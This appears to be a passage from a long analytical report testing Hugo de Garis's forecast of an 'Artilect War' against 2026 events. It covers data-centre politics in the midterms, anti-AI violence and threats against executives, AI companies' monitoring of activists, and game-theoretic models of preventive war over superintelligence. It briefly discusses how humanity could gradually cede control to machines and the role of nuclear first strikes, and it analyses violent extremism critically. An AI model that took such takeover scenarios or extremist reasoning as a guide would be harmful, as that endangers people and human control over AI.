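Jedlička objects that many scenarios of AI gradually taking over describe a society that slides into disaster without meaningful opposition. The data-centre votes are good evidence for his objection. They also show that people can obstruct the building of superintelligence without having an opinion about it. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity.

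This opposition may not last, because many of these voters want things that companies can provide. GZERO Media (2026) notes that Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity. A developer that built its own power station and cut everyone's bills would satisfy Spanberger's voters without accepting any limits on the AI it trained.

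Other objections are harder to settle with money. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some suspected that the centres would be used to spy on them. When he explained that data centres run satellite navigation and Netflix, they answered that those already worked pretty well. Persily thinks that wider anxieties about AI affect how people see the buildings, though he considers the complaints about water and bills reasonable in themselves. Developers could also build elsewhere. Elon Musk, whose rocket company would profit from data centres in space, said after the election that they were looking "pretty appealing right now". In de Garis's 2001 story, the Cosmists go into space to escape the voters.

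### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress. With a few races undecided, WilmerHale counted 256 Democratic seats to 169 Republican in the House of Representatives, and 55 to 44 in the Senate. The Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates whose platforms included hard-line opposition to data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

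Campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, according to figures Gage takes from the news site Transformer. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules or wanted to punish the industry spent $44.4 million.

| Group | Main backers | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | One light federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
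| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for the most powerful models | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Workers in the AI industry, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the industry's money a liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

South Carolina's Senate race attracted the most attention. Leading the Future spent at least $3.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bills. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future. Less than four weeks after the vote, he and Sam Altman proposed limits on superintelligence.

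The effect of the money is easy to overstate. Public First's record is the most useful for judging it, because the group backed candidates of both parties on the same issue. If its support had decided races, its Republicans should have done well too, but with few exceptions they lost along with other Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had 11 successes between them, but only ten candidates lost, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat.

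Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI boosters. This finding calls for similar caution, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too, whatever voters thought about AI.

Polls gave very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters, depending on the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a pre-election NBC poll in which 3% of voters chose data centres as the country's most important issue. Buchanan's firm put AI's share of what drove people's votes at 1%, the lowest of any option. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports more than half. People who have to choose a single issue will usually choose the cost of living, but they can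 still call data centres a major factor when asked separately, partly because data centres raise the cost of living. None of the questions shows whether AI or data centres changed anyone's vote.

The issue helped Democrats somewhat. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. CBS found that most opponents of a local data centre voted Democratic, but that most Republicans didn't want one either and still voted Republican. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, yet Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised the subject tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats gained little from opposing data centres because Republican candidates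 had turned against them too. Another possible explanation is that the Democrats in the hardest races advertised the most.

Commentators disagreed about how much AI had helped the Democrats win the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres contributed to the win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer, argues that AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He still expects the result to decide what happens to AI, and expects Congress to pass tough safety standards and compulsory testing within months. WilmerHale stresses how prominent the issue had become and tells companies to prepare for hearings and subpoenas.

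Hashim is probably right about the cause. An unpopular president and high prices are enough to explain a landslide, and hardly anyone ranked AI as their top issue. His prediction about Congress is much less certain. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans, and the president could still veto the bill.

### The president and the courts

In August, when most politicians were moving away from data centres, Trump wrote that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". His statements during the autumn were less consistent. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by his director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters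 reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

A president who says all of this gives his supporters no clear position to adopt, so voters have probably been slower to divide by party. He can still stop a law almost alone, because overriding his veto would take at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

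Rather than wait for Congress, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The plaintiffs are making the Terran argument, but in court rather than as the vigilantes de Garis forecast. Other people had already attacked AI companies before the suit was filed. Even if the plaintiffs won, an American court couldn't stop a laboratory in China from developing such models.

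### Other countries

De Garis forecast a division of all humanity, but Americans are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked in 2025. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea.

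Pew's survey didn't cover China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of people in the Netherlands. This gap of more than 40 points is too large to dismiss, but Ipsos recruits online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. They were also judging products, and someone who likes a translation app may still be horrified by superintelligence.

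These differences fit a conflict between countries better than one between philosophies. If most Americans came to want a ban and most Chinese didn't, each government would be acting for its own public, and the Terrans and Cosmists within each country would matter less. Any agreement would also need trust, but in a Pew survey of March 2025, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI properly. The parties disagreed more about the European Union, which 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted.

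### What would count as a lasting party divide

By December 2026, American politicians had divided by party over data centres, and perhaps over regulation, while voters in both parties remained about equally uneasy. Republican politicians' position on data centres is unstable because most of their supporters disagree with it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had already become more sceptical before he lost his seat. If other Republicans also become more sceptical, the clearest difference between the parties could disappear by the next election.

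An analyst quoted by GZERO Media suggests watching for a politician who comes to dominate a party by campaigning on AI, as Trump did on trade. That would be good evidence of a lasting divide, since Trump's victory changed both who voted Republican and what Republicans believed about tariffs. No politician has done this yet. Bannon would like someone to, but he has no candidate, and Spanberger campaigned on electricity rather than AI.

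The next Democratic presidency will be another test. If Democrats then trust the government to regulate AI and Republicans stop trusting it, the present gap was only about Trump. The gap over companies is a better guide. If that gap lasts through a change of president and keeps growing, and if primary voters start rejecting politicians who take the other party's side on AI, it will have become a party issue as abortion did.

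Even that wouldn't produce the parties de Garis predicted. Democrats who distrust AI companies might want the government to build superintelligence instead, and Republicans who welcome data centres might not want them to run anything more capable than today's models. His forecast would come true only if supporters of the two parties gave pollsters clearly different answers about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, and cared enough about it to vote against a candidate they agreed with on everything else.

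## Violence against AI companies and whether it is likely to spread

Nearly everyone who fought data centres in 2026 did so through votes, petitions and council meetings, but de Garis's forecast depends on the few who turn to violence. In his scenario, some Terrans sabotage companies and kill their heads many years before any army gets involved, so people can already compare this early part of the war with events.

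### Kaczynski's case for a revolution

The best-known person to have killed to stop technology is Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and *The Washington Post* published it that September. His brother recognised the ideas and the style and went to the FBI. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

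Kaczynski began the essay by arguing that people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach some of them by their own decisions. In his view, industrial society feeds most people in return for little more than obedience, and they fill the gap with hobbies and careers that never quite satisfy them. He then argued that technology removes freedom in steps that each look like a gain. When cars were new, for example, nobody had to buy one, and a driver could go further than a walker. Then towns spread out until most people needed a car to get to work, and drivers had to have licences and insurance and obey traffic laws.

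He argued that people could not keep the good parts of the industrial system without the rest. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, computers and a rich economy to pay for them. He concluded that reform would fail and that only a worldwide revolution against the system could restore freedom. He accepted that many people would die when the system collapsed.

Kaczynski also wrote about intelligent machines, and doubted that they would need to seize power. He thought people would let computers make more and more decisions because the computers made better ones, until society became too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This is close to de Garis's "creeping Cosmism" and remains one of the more plausible accounts of how people could lose control without a fight.

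The argument from there to revolution is much weaker. Governments have removed lead from petrol and banned chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without taking away people's cars and refrigerators. Superintelligence may be harder to give up, because a country that did so alone would fear its rivals. But that is a reason to want a treaty, which would leave hospitals running as usual. Kaczynski's revolution against industry would also kill billions of people if it succeeded, because synthetic fertiliser grows the food for roughly half of humanity. A Terran who wants humanity to survive would have to oppose him.

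His bombs won him readers, which was part of their purpose, but no revolution followed.

### Research on anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, traces anti-technology extremism after Kaczynski in *Stop the Machines* (2025). He finds hostility to technology among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and ecofascists, and warns that such extremism is growing. Its followers see technology as a single system of domination, so they regard laboratories, phone masts and power lines as parts of the same enemy.

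The attacks have been scattered. In 2011 a Mexican group that feared nanotechnology sent a parcel bomb that injured two professors at the Monterrey Institute of Technology. The next year two Italian anarchists shot the chief executive of a nuclear engineering company in the leg in Genoa, and a court later convicted them. In the spring of 2020 people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts, many of them because of a false rumour that 5G signals spread the coronavirus. A rumour and a large number of frightened people with free time were enough to cause the fires without any organisation, and the fires mostly stopped within months.

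Lubrano's research makes it more plausible that opposition to AI could turn violent, since people with very different politics have already attacked technology. It gives less support to de Garis's forecast of a Terran army, because ecofascists and anarchists would probably fight each other sooner than join the same side, and many people in these circles don't want to save industrial humanity.

### Attacks and threats since April 2026

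| Date | Event | Motive given | Harm | Legal position when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | A man allegedly throws a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, then threatens OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of human extinction | A burnt gate; no injuries | State and federal charges; plea of not guilty to attempted murder |
| 15 April 2026 | A man walks into Anthropic's San Francisco office and says that an executive may be killed | He said he wanted to warn the executive | None | No arrest |
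| August 2026 | A Claude user allegedly writes that he has a rifle and names Dario Amodei as his target | He later said he was joking | None | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Mid-September 2026 | About ten people vandalise two AI buildings in Montreal | Graffiti reading "burn the data centers" | Smashed windows | Police questioned one woman and let her go |
| Reported 3 December 2026 | A man in South Korea threatens Anthropic's headquarters in a chat with Claude | Unclear | None | Police visited him and found no dangerous materials |

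The attack on Altman's home is by far the most serious of these. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, travelled from Texas to kill Altman (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Police allegedly found him outside OpenAI's headquarters with a document called "Your Last Warning", in which he argued for killing AI company heads and investors, admitted an attempt on Altman's life and asked others to join his movement. Fortune (2026) quotes court documents in which he writes of "our impending extinction".

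The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, who is presumed innocent, faces federal and state charges. The federal charges concern the firebomb and the damage, and carry up to 20 years in prison on one count and 10 on the other. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and carry a possible sentence of 19 years to life (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In July the defense said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

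If the prosecutors are right about the document, he had almost exactly the motive that de Garis gives his Terrans. Psychosis wouldn't rule that out, because a person can be ill and still take the subject of his fears from the world around him. Researchers have found mental illness to be much more common among lone terrorists than among members of terrorist groups. But his illness makes him a poor guide to what other frightened people will do. If most Terrans who try to kill are having a breakdown, they will be dangerous and unpredictable but not much good at organising.

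If the attacker had an accomplice, the firebombing would be harder to treat as an isolated act. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. There were also reports of gunfire at Altman's home a few days after the firebombing, but gunfire in a large American city can have many causes, and it counts as an attack on AI only if investigators find a connection.

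The threats against Anthropic are harder to judge, partly because the accounts conflict. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) places the man in the lobby a few days after the August messages about Amodei. But the story comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times carried in July as *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), so the April date in Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) is much more likely. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* puts Anthropic's call to the police about Amodei a year earlier. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes the South Korean case as an international police operation that began with one man's conversation with a chatbot.

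Montreal is the only case in the table in which a group acted together. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, calls the attack a ransacking, while the police described broken windows and painted walls. One of the buildings houses Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so a Terran who knew this would have left the institute alone. Either the vandals didn't know or they objected to all AI research, and in both cases they were fighting over something other than species dominance.

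### How far de Garis's sequence has gone

| Step in de Garis's forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Groups that hate the builders of artilects | Many hostile people, and protest groups that reject violence; no known organisation of assassins |
| Sabotage | Vandalism in Montreal and an alleged attempt to break into OpenAI's headquarters; no laboratory put out of action |
| Murder of company heads | One alleged attempt; nobody killed |
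| Bodyguards | Common for executives, and some companies also protect other prominent staff |
| A serious accident, then a worldwide ban on smarter machines | Neither |
| Cosmists use force against Terrans | No known case |

De Garis deserves some credit for getting the likely target and motive about right in 2001, when hardly anyone thought the head of an AI company would need a guard.

These early steps would also occur if he were wrong about the Artilect War, so seeing them should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it is approaching. Any rich and disliked industry attracts threats. A gunman killed Brian Thompson, who ran the insurance company UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024, but few people see his killing as the start of a wider conflict over health insurance. Executive protection was also spreading well before the attack on Altman. Il Post reports that nearly 40%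 of the leading technology companies disclosed spending on it in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier.

Liferaft, a company that searches the web for threats against businesses, found that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The attack on Altman happened in the middle of that period, and a famous crime prompts a burst of angry posts and tasteless jokes and leads people to look for such posts more carefully. Liferaft also sells protection against the danger it measures. The rise in online threats may well be real, but it doesn't imply that the number of people prepared to act also rose sevenfold.

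Better evidence for de Garis's forecast would be a series of attacks by people who knew one another, claimed responsibility under one name, and found neighbours willing to hide them. There was no sign of this by December 2026.

### Guards, monitoring and pressure from the builders' side

A war would need violence from both sides, and supporters of AI have not been shooting at protesters. But some of them hold a belief that could excuse it. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" calls the deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and somebody who took that literally could reason his way to violence as easily as any Terran. Andreessen has spent his money on elections instead. People who are getting most of what they want have little reason to fight, so the supporters' restraint so far is weak evidence of how they would react if a law stopped them from building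 something.

AI companies put pressure on their critics by legal and mostly quiet means. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of those nonprofits, said a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home.

Anthropic's monitoring of activists has drawn more attention. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, described it in *The American Prospect* in autumn 2026. In a podcast interview, a manager at the company's security centre recalled an executive's visit to a large city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a firm Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward, and the security team took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance. Anthropic also keeps track of "persons of interest". It told *The Wall Street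 Journal* that this helps it notice early when somebody's behaviour is getting worse. The newspaper found that the company had been watching several people who were later involved in incidents reported to the police.

Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. The term is loaded, but he is right that the company wants to predict attacks. Its advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists activism, along with terrorism and crime, among the "global threats" the hire will track.

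Sending an executive to another door harms nobody, and a company that ignored a man in its lobby talking about murder would be negligent. It is harder to decide how to treat people who have only said something. Suppose a million people write furious messages about AI, ten of them mean to attack someone, and a computer classifies 99% of both groups correctly. It will flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 people who were only angry. Human reviewers can remove most of those. Brinsa describes such a review in another case, in which Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa complains that nobody outside the company knows what threshold the reviewers apply.

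In the case of the Claude user and Amodei, Anthropic reported the man to the San Francisco police but then declined to show them his messages, citing its own policy, according to Boguslaw's summary of local reporting. This left the police without the evidence for the accusation. A legal expert told Common Dreams that as AI companies "become more hated", they will face more pressure to report people, including some whom the police have no reason to pursue.

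Good security makes an assassination less likely to succeed. But if a company treats peaceful protesters like terrorists, it may persuade some of their friends that peaceful protest achieves nothing. Wilkins writes that scores of Americans have also been arrested after protests or confrontations at local meetings about data centres, and such police action is the closest thing so far to force on the builders' behalf.

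In 2026, security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay. Their union leader asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its staff to work from home.

### Who makes people violent?

Some people blame the violence on warnings about AI. If respected scientists keep saying that a handful of identifiable men are about to get everyone killed, a listener may conclude that he is entitled to stop them. De Garis wrote that argument for his Terrans, and a few of his listeners applied it to him. The phrase "our impending extinction" in the Altman case is the best piece of evidence for this view.

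Others blame the industry's marketing. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that presenting AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. Il Post adds that executives spent years advertising their products as replacements for workers while predicting upheaval, even apocalypse, and only recently began to sound reassuring. On this account, people who are told that AI will take their jobs whatever they do, and that voting can't prevent it, no longer have a reason to be patient.

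Amodei, who has warned about AI as often as any executive, rejects most of the blame for the public's hostility. He wrote that the hostility is "fundamentally a crisis of trust", because ordinary people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, and it accounts for hostility better than violence, since most people who distrust companies never attack them.

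In 2025, 43% of Americans, or more than 100 million adults, were concerned that AI might end the human race. If warnings about this danger alone made people violent, there would be far more violence than there has been. The same is true of talk about AI's inevitability, which has reached just as many people. But a message that rarely leads to violence can still get somebody killed if its audience is large enough, so the small number of attackers doesn't rule out either message as a contributing cause.

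The claims that AI will kill everyone and that it can't be stopped are probably most dangerous together. Someone who believes AI will kill everyone unless Congress prevents it has a reason to campaign, and someone who thinks AI can't be stopped but will turn out fairly well has a reason to get on with life. Someone who believes both claims has neither reason, and AI companies have often made both.

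The risk of violence is not a reason to stop warning about extinction. If the danger is real, silence would be worse than occasional attacks. Speakers can say plainly what lawful action might achieve and avoid calling individual engineers murderers. The prominent opponents of superintelligence who support force want governments to use it to uphold an agreement, which is very different from an individual throwing a firebomb. But that distinction is easily lost when a book is summarized in a short video.

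### Earlier violent movements

| Movement | Attacks | People its members killed | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–1816 | Up to 1,000 knitting frames destroyed around Nottingham in the first year or so, and many machines elsewhere | One mill owner | Soldiers, hangings and transportation |
| Animal and environmental extremists, United States, 1990 to mid-2004 | More than 1,200 crimes | None | Their own rules against hurting people; prosecutions |
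| Anti-abortion extremists, United States, 1977–2022 | 42 bombings and 200 arsons | 11 | Federal protection of clinics, prosecutions and rejection by the wider movement |

The figure for animal and environmental extremists comes from the FBI and includes a lot of vandalism. The anti-abortion figures come from the National Abortion Federation, which represents the clinics. The rows therefore don't measure quite the same thing, but they show the scale well enough.

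The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines that employers were using to cut wages and make cheap, shoddy goods, but they often spared the machines of those who paid properly. In April 1812 a group of them shot dead William Horsfall, a mill owner near Huddersfield. By then the government had made machine-breaking a capital crime, and it sent around 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Soldiers and armed mill guards killed several more during attacks on mills, so the supporters of the machines, acting mostly through the state, killed far more people than their opponents did.

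AI companies under serious attack would depend on the state for protection, as mill owners did against the Luddites, and the soldiers defending the companies might have no opinion about godlike AI. Many of the demands of AI's opponents are also negotiable, as the Luddites' were.

Anti-abortion extremists are a closer match for the Terrans, because they believed they were killing a few people to save a great many. Tens of millions of Americans say that abortion is the killing of a child, yet extremists committed 11 murders in 46 years. Very few people kill, even when they sincerely believe that a mass killing is going on nearby at a known address.

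Abortion clinics suffered bombings and arson for about sixteen years before anyone murdered a doctor, in Florida in 1993. Four more people had died by the end of 1994. Congress responded that year with a law against violence and obstruction at clinics, and the killings became rarer, though the deadliest single attack came in 2015. So the absence of deaths in the first year of attacks on AI companies is weak evidence about what will happen in the next fifteen.

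Animal-rights extremists show that a movement can do a lot of damage without killing. The Animal Liberation Front told its members, who broke into laboratories and burned buildings, to avoid harming any animal, including humans. The AI protest groups have a similar rule, as might be expected of a movement that exists to save human lives. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, faced a test of this rule in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat against its staff by a former Stop AI organiser. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a fellow member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and the companies about him.

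This was probably more useful than any software, because his colleagues knew him and a company could only have read his posts. It also helps if a movement gives angry people a way to act on the danger without killing anyone, such as joining a protest and risking arrest. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reports that demonstrators were arrested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, as its shares began trading.

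Some differences between AI and abortion make violence less likely to spread, while others make it more likely. Murdering a doctor might leave a whole region without a clinic, but murdering one company head would not remove the researchers, the data centres or the rival companies. It would also discredit the people asking for a law. A Terran who thought strategically would therefore avoid assassination, at least while several companies were in the race. However, opponents of abortion could always try again next year, while someone who expects superintelligence in eighteen months may feel that there will be no later chance to stop it, and the companies' own forecasts reinforce that feeling.

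If opponents of AI became about as violent as opponents of abortion have been, Americans could expect roughly five bombings or arsons a year and a murder every four years. Violence at about that rate, or slightly below it, seems more likely than either peace or an uprising. It would ruin some lives and make AI companies even more secretive. But police and courts would handle it as ordinary crime, and most people who want to stop superintelligence would be glad to see the attackers caught.

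The estimate could be too low if peaceful opponents keep persuading the public but fail to change what happens. In November 2026, voters had just shown that they could block data centres, and Congress was about to change hands, so anyone tempted by violence had reason to believe that voting still worked. A series of vetoes, followed by mass layoffs or a fatal accident, would remove that reason. Murders of abortion doctors began after years of large, peaceful blockades had failed to close clinics permanently, and within weeks of a president who supported abortion rights taking office.

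## Whether a factional dispute could become a world war

Police can deal with arsonists, but the last two steps of de Garis's forecast, the Terrans' first strike and the war that kills billions, would take armies. Political scientists have studied the reasoning behind such a strike for decades, and it is sounder than it may look. The predicted death toll is much less reliable because it is based on a graph with three points.

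### Why the weakening side might strike first

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to make one. Part of his answer is that nobody can enforce the deal. Leaders whose country is growing stronger may promise to be generous later, but their opponents know that they will have no reason to keep the promise once they are strong.

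Suppose the Terrans value control over whether anyone builds artilects at 1, with 0.3 for having their way now and 0.7 for having it later. If they fight now, they have a 0.7 probability of winning all of it, but the war does them 0.1 of harm whether they win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to them.

If the Terrans wait, their chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 once artilects exist. The Cosmists can give them everything they want until then, which is worth 0.3. Fearon's model multiplies later gains and harms by 0.7, so a later war would gain the Terrans only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 on average and do them 0.07 of harm. The Cosmists could therefore safely refuse them everything at that point. Waiting is worth at most 0.3 to the Terrans, less than fighting now, so they fight.

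Now suppose a verified limit on the machines keeps the Terrans' chance of winning at 0.7. A later war would then be worth 0.49 − 0.07 = 0.42 to them, and the Cosmists would have to concede at least that much to avoid it. Waiting is now worth up to 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. Even if the later war reduced their payoff by the full 0.1, waiting would be worth up to 0.69, still more than fighting now.

| Situation | Value of fighting now | Greatest value of waiting | Result |
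|---|---|---|---|
| Chance falls to 0.1; war costs 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | The Terrans fight |
| Verified limit keeps the chance at 0.7; war costs 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Peace is possible |
| Chance falls to 0.1; war costs 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | The Terrans wait |

An imperfect limit can be enough. With the other figures unchanged, peace is possible if the Terrans' chance of winning later stays above about 53%. Without any limit, the Terrans wait if the loss from war exceeds 0.4.

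They may also wait if they doubt that artilects are coming. If artilects arrive with probability *r*, and the Terrans' chance otherwise stays at 0.7, waiting is worth up to 0.72 − 0.42*r*, which is more than 0.6 when *r* is below about 29%. A Terran therefore needs some confidence that artilects will arrive before a first strike makes sense, even if the losses from war would be fairly small.

The example assumes that each side acts as one, knows the odds and the losses a war would bring, and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that the winner gets everything permanently and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. The last assumption is reasonable here, because a limit on machine intelligence can be high or low. But de Garis's Terrans don't care only about the average result. They insist on zero risk, so they would accept only a limit they trusted completely.

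Fearon's typical attacker is less desperate than a Terran. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, not necessarily an invasion. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia had promised to leave Austria-Hungary alone in the Balkans, nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this worry made Germany more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause the war by itself.

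Robert Powell (2006) later traced preventive war and other failures of commitment to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case. De Garis therefore has fairly good reason to think that a deadline could make an attack rational, if his Terrans are right about what happens after it.

### Factions without armies

The Terrans in the example can decide to fight and then do so, but real opponents of superintelligence belong to many organisations, live in the same cities as the people building it, and couldn't agree on terms for peace, let alone a date for an attack. De Garis's 2008 paper avoids this problem by having the Terrans stage a coup against a world government. Without a world government, opponents would have to take over every country capable of building artilects at about the same time, because any government they missed could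 continue the work.

Political factions have acquired armies before. In July 1936 much of the Spanish army rebelled, and factions that had fought through elections and street violence were at war within days. This precedent supports de Garis's forecast because it shows how quickly soldiers can choose sides. But Spaniards had been quarrelling for years about land, religion, regional autonomy and who should rule. AI would have to matter as much to the officers of some large army as all those issues did in Spain, and in the United States both main parties are still internally divided over it.

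Governments already have armies, so a war over superintelligence is much more likely to be between states than between Cosmists and Terrans. The sides would also differ from those two factions, because a government may want its own superintelligence, roughly as Cosmists do, but fear a rival's, as Terrans would.

### How far superintelligence would shift power

Under Fearon's argument, a government has a reason to attack only if a rival's superintelligence would leave that government nearly helpless. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies his model to AI, puts the chance of such helplessness above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. Countries normally punish a broken treaty by cutting trade or military ties, but this wouldn't work against a country that no longer needed those ties. The essay proposes, among other remedies, training the AI to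 refuse to help its owners overpower other nations. This commitment would be credible if rivals could verify it, though the owners might later train a more obedient system.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why ordinary nuclear deterrence might not help in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Two nuclear powers can survive by waiting because each has to fear retaliation if it attacks. In the paper's formula, if a first strike has only a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, each extra unit of damage from retaliation raises the prize needed to justify the strike by nine units. The paper argues that waiting is not safe in an AGI race, because a leader that controls its AGI will dominate everyone else and nobody can strike back, while a leader that loses control will ruin its rivals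 as well as itself.

Fearon disagrees about the size of the shift. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A country with swarms of brilliant drones would still hesitate to invade one that could destroy several of its cities with missiles or with bombs smuggled in beforehand. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI doesn't become helpless, and the main reason for a preventive war disappears. His argument is strong for AGI and the first years after it, but it is harder to apply to something as far beyond us as de Garis's artilects, because nobody can list everything such a machine might invent.

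Ben Zweibelson, who directs a strategy group at U.S. Space Command, is far more alarmed. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he divides people into three AI "tribes". *Boomers* think AI will hit some limit and remain a tool, *doomers* expect a catastrophe, and *groomers* think AGI is unstoppable but manageable with care. None is quite Cosmist, because even the groomers want AI to improve human life.

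Zweibelson adds that a frightened rival might launch a nuclear first strike on a country about to reach AGI, because that country may be vulnerable only in the short period before it can use the technology. He also imagines a popular revolt by "neo-Luddites", but expects it to fail because people could not outthink the machines. This supports de Garis's view that Terrans who wait will lose, although in Zweibelson's scenario a government strikes first. But his evidence consists mainly of invented scenarios and other writers' forecasts, and he assumes that no defence against AGI is possible, which Fearon disputes.

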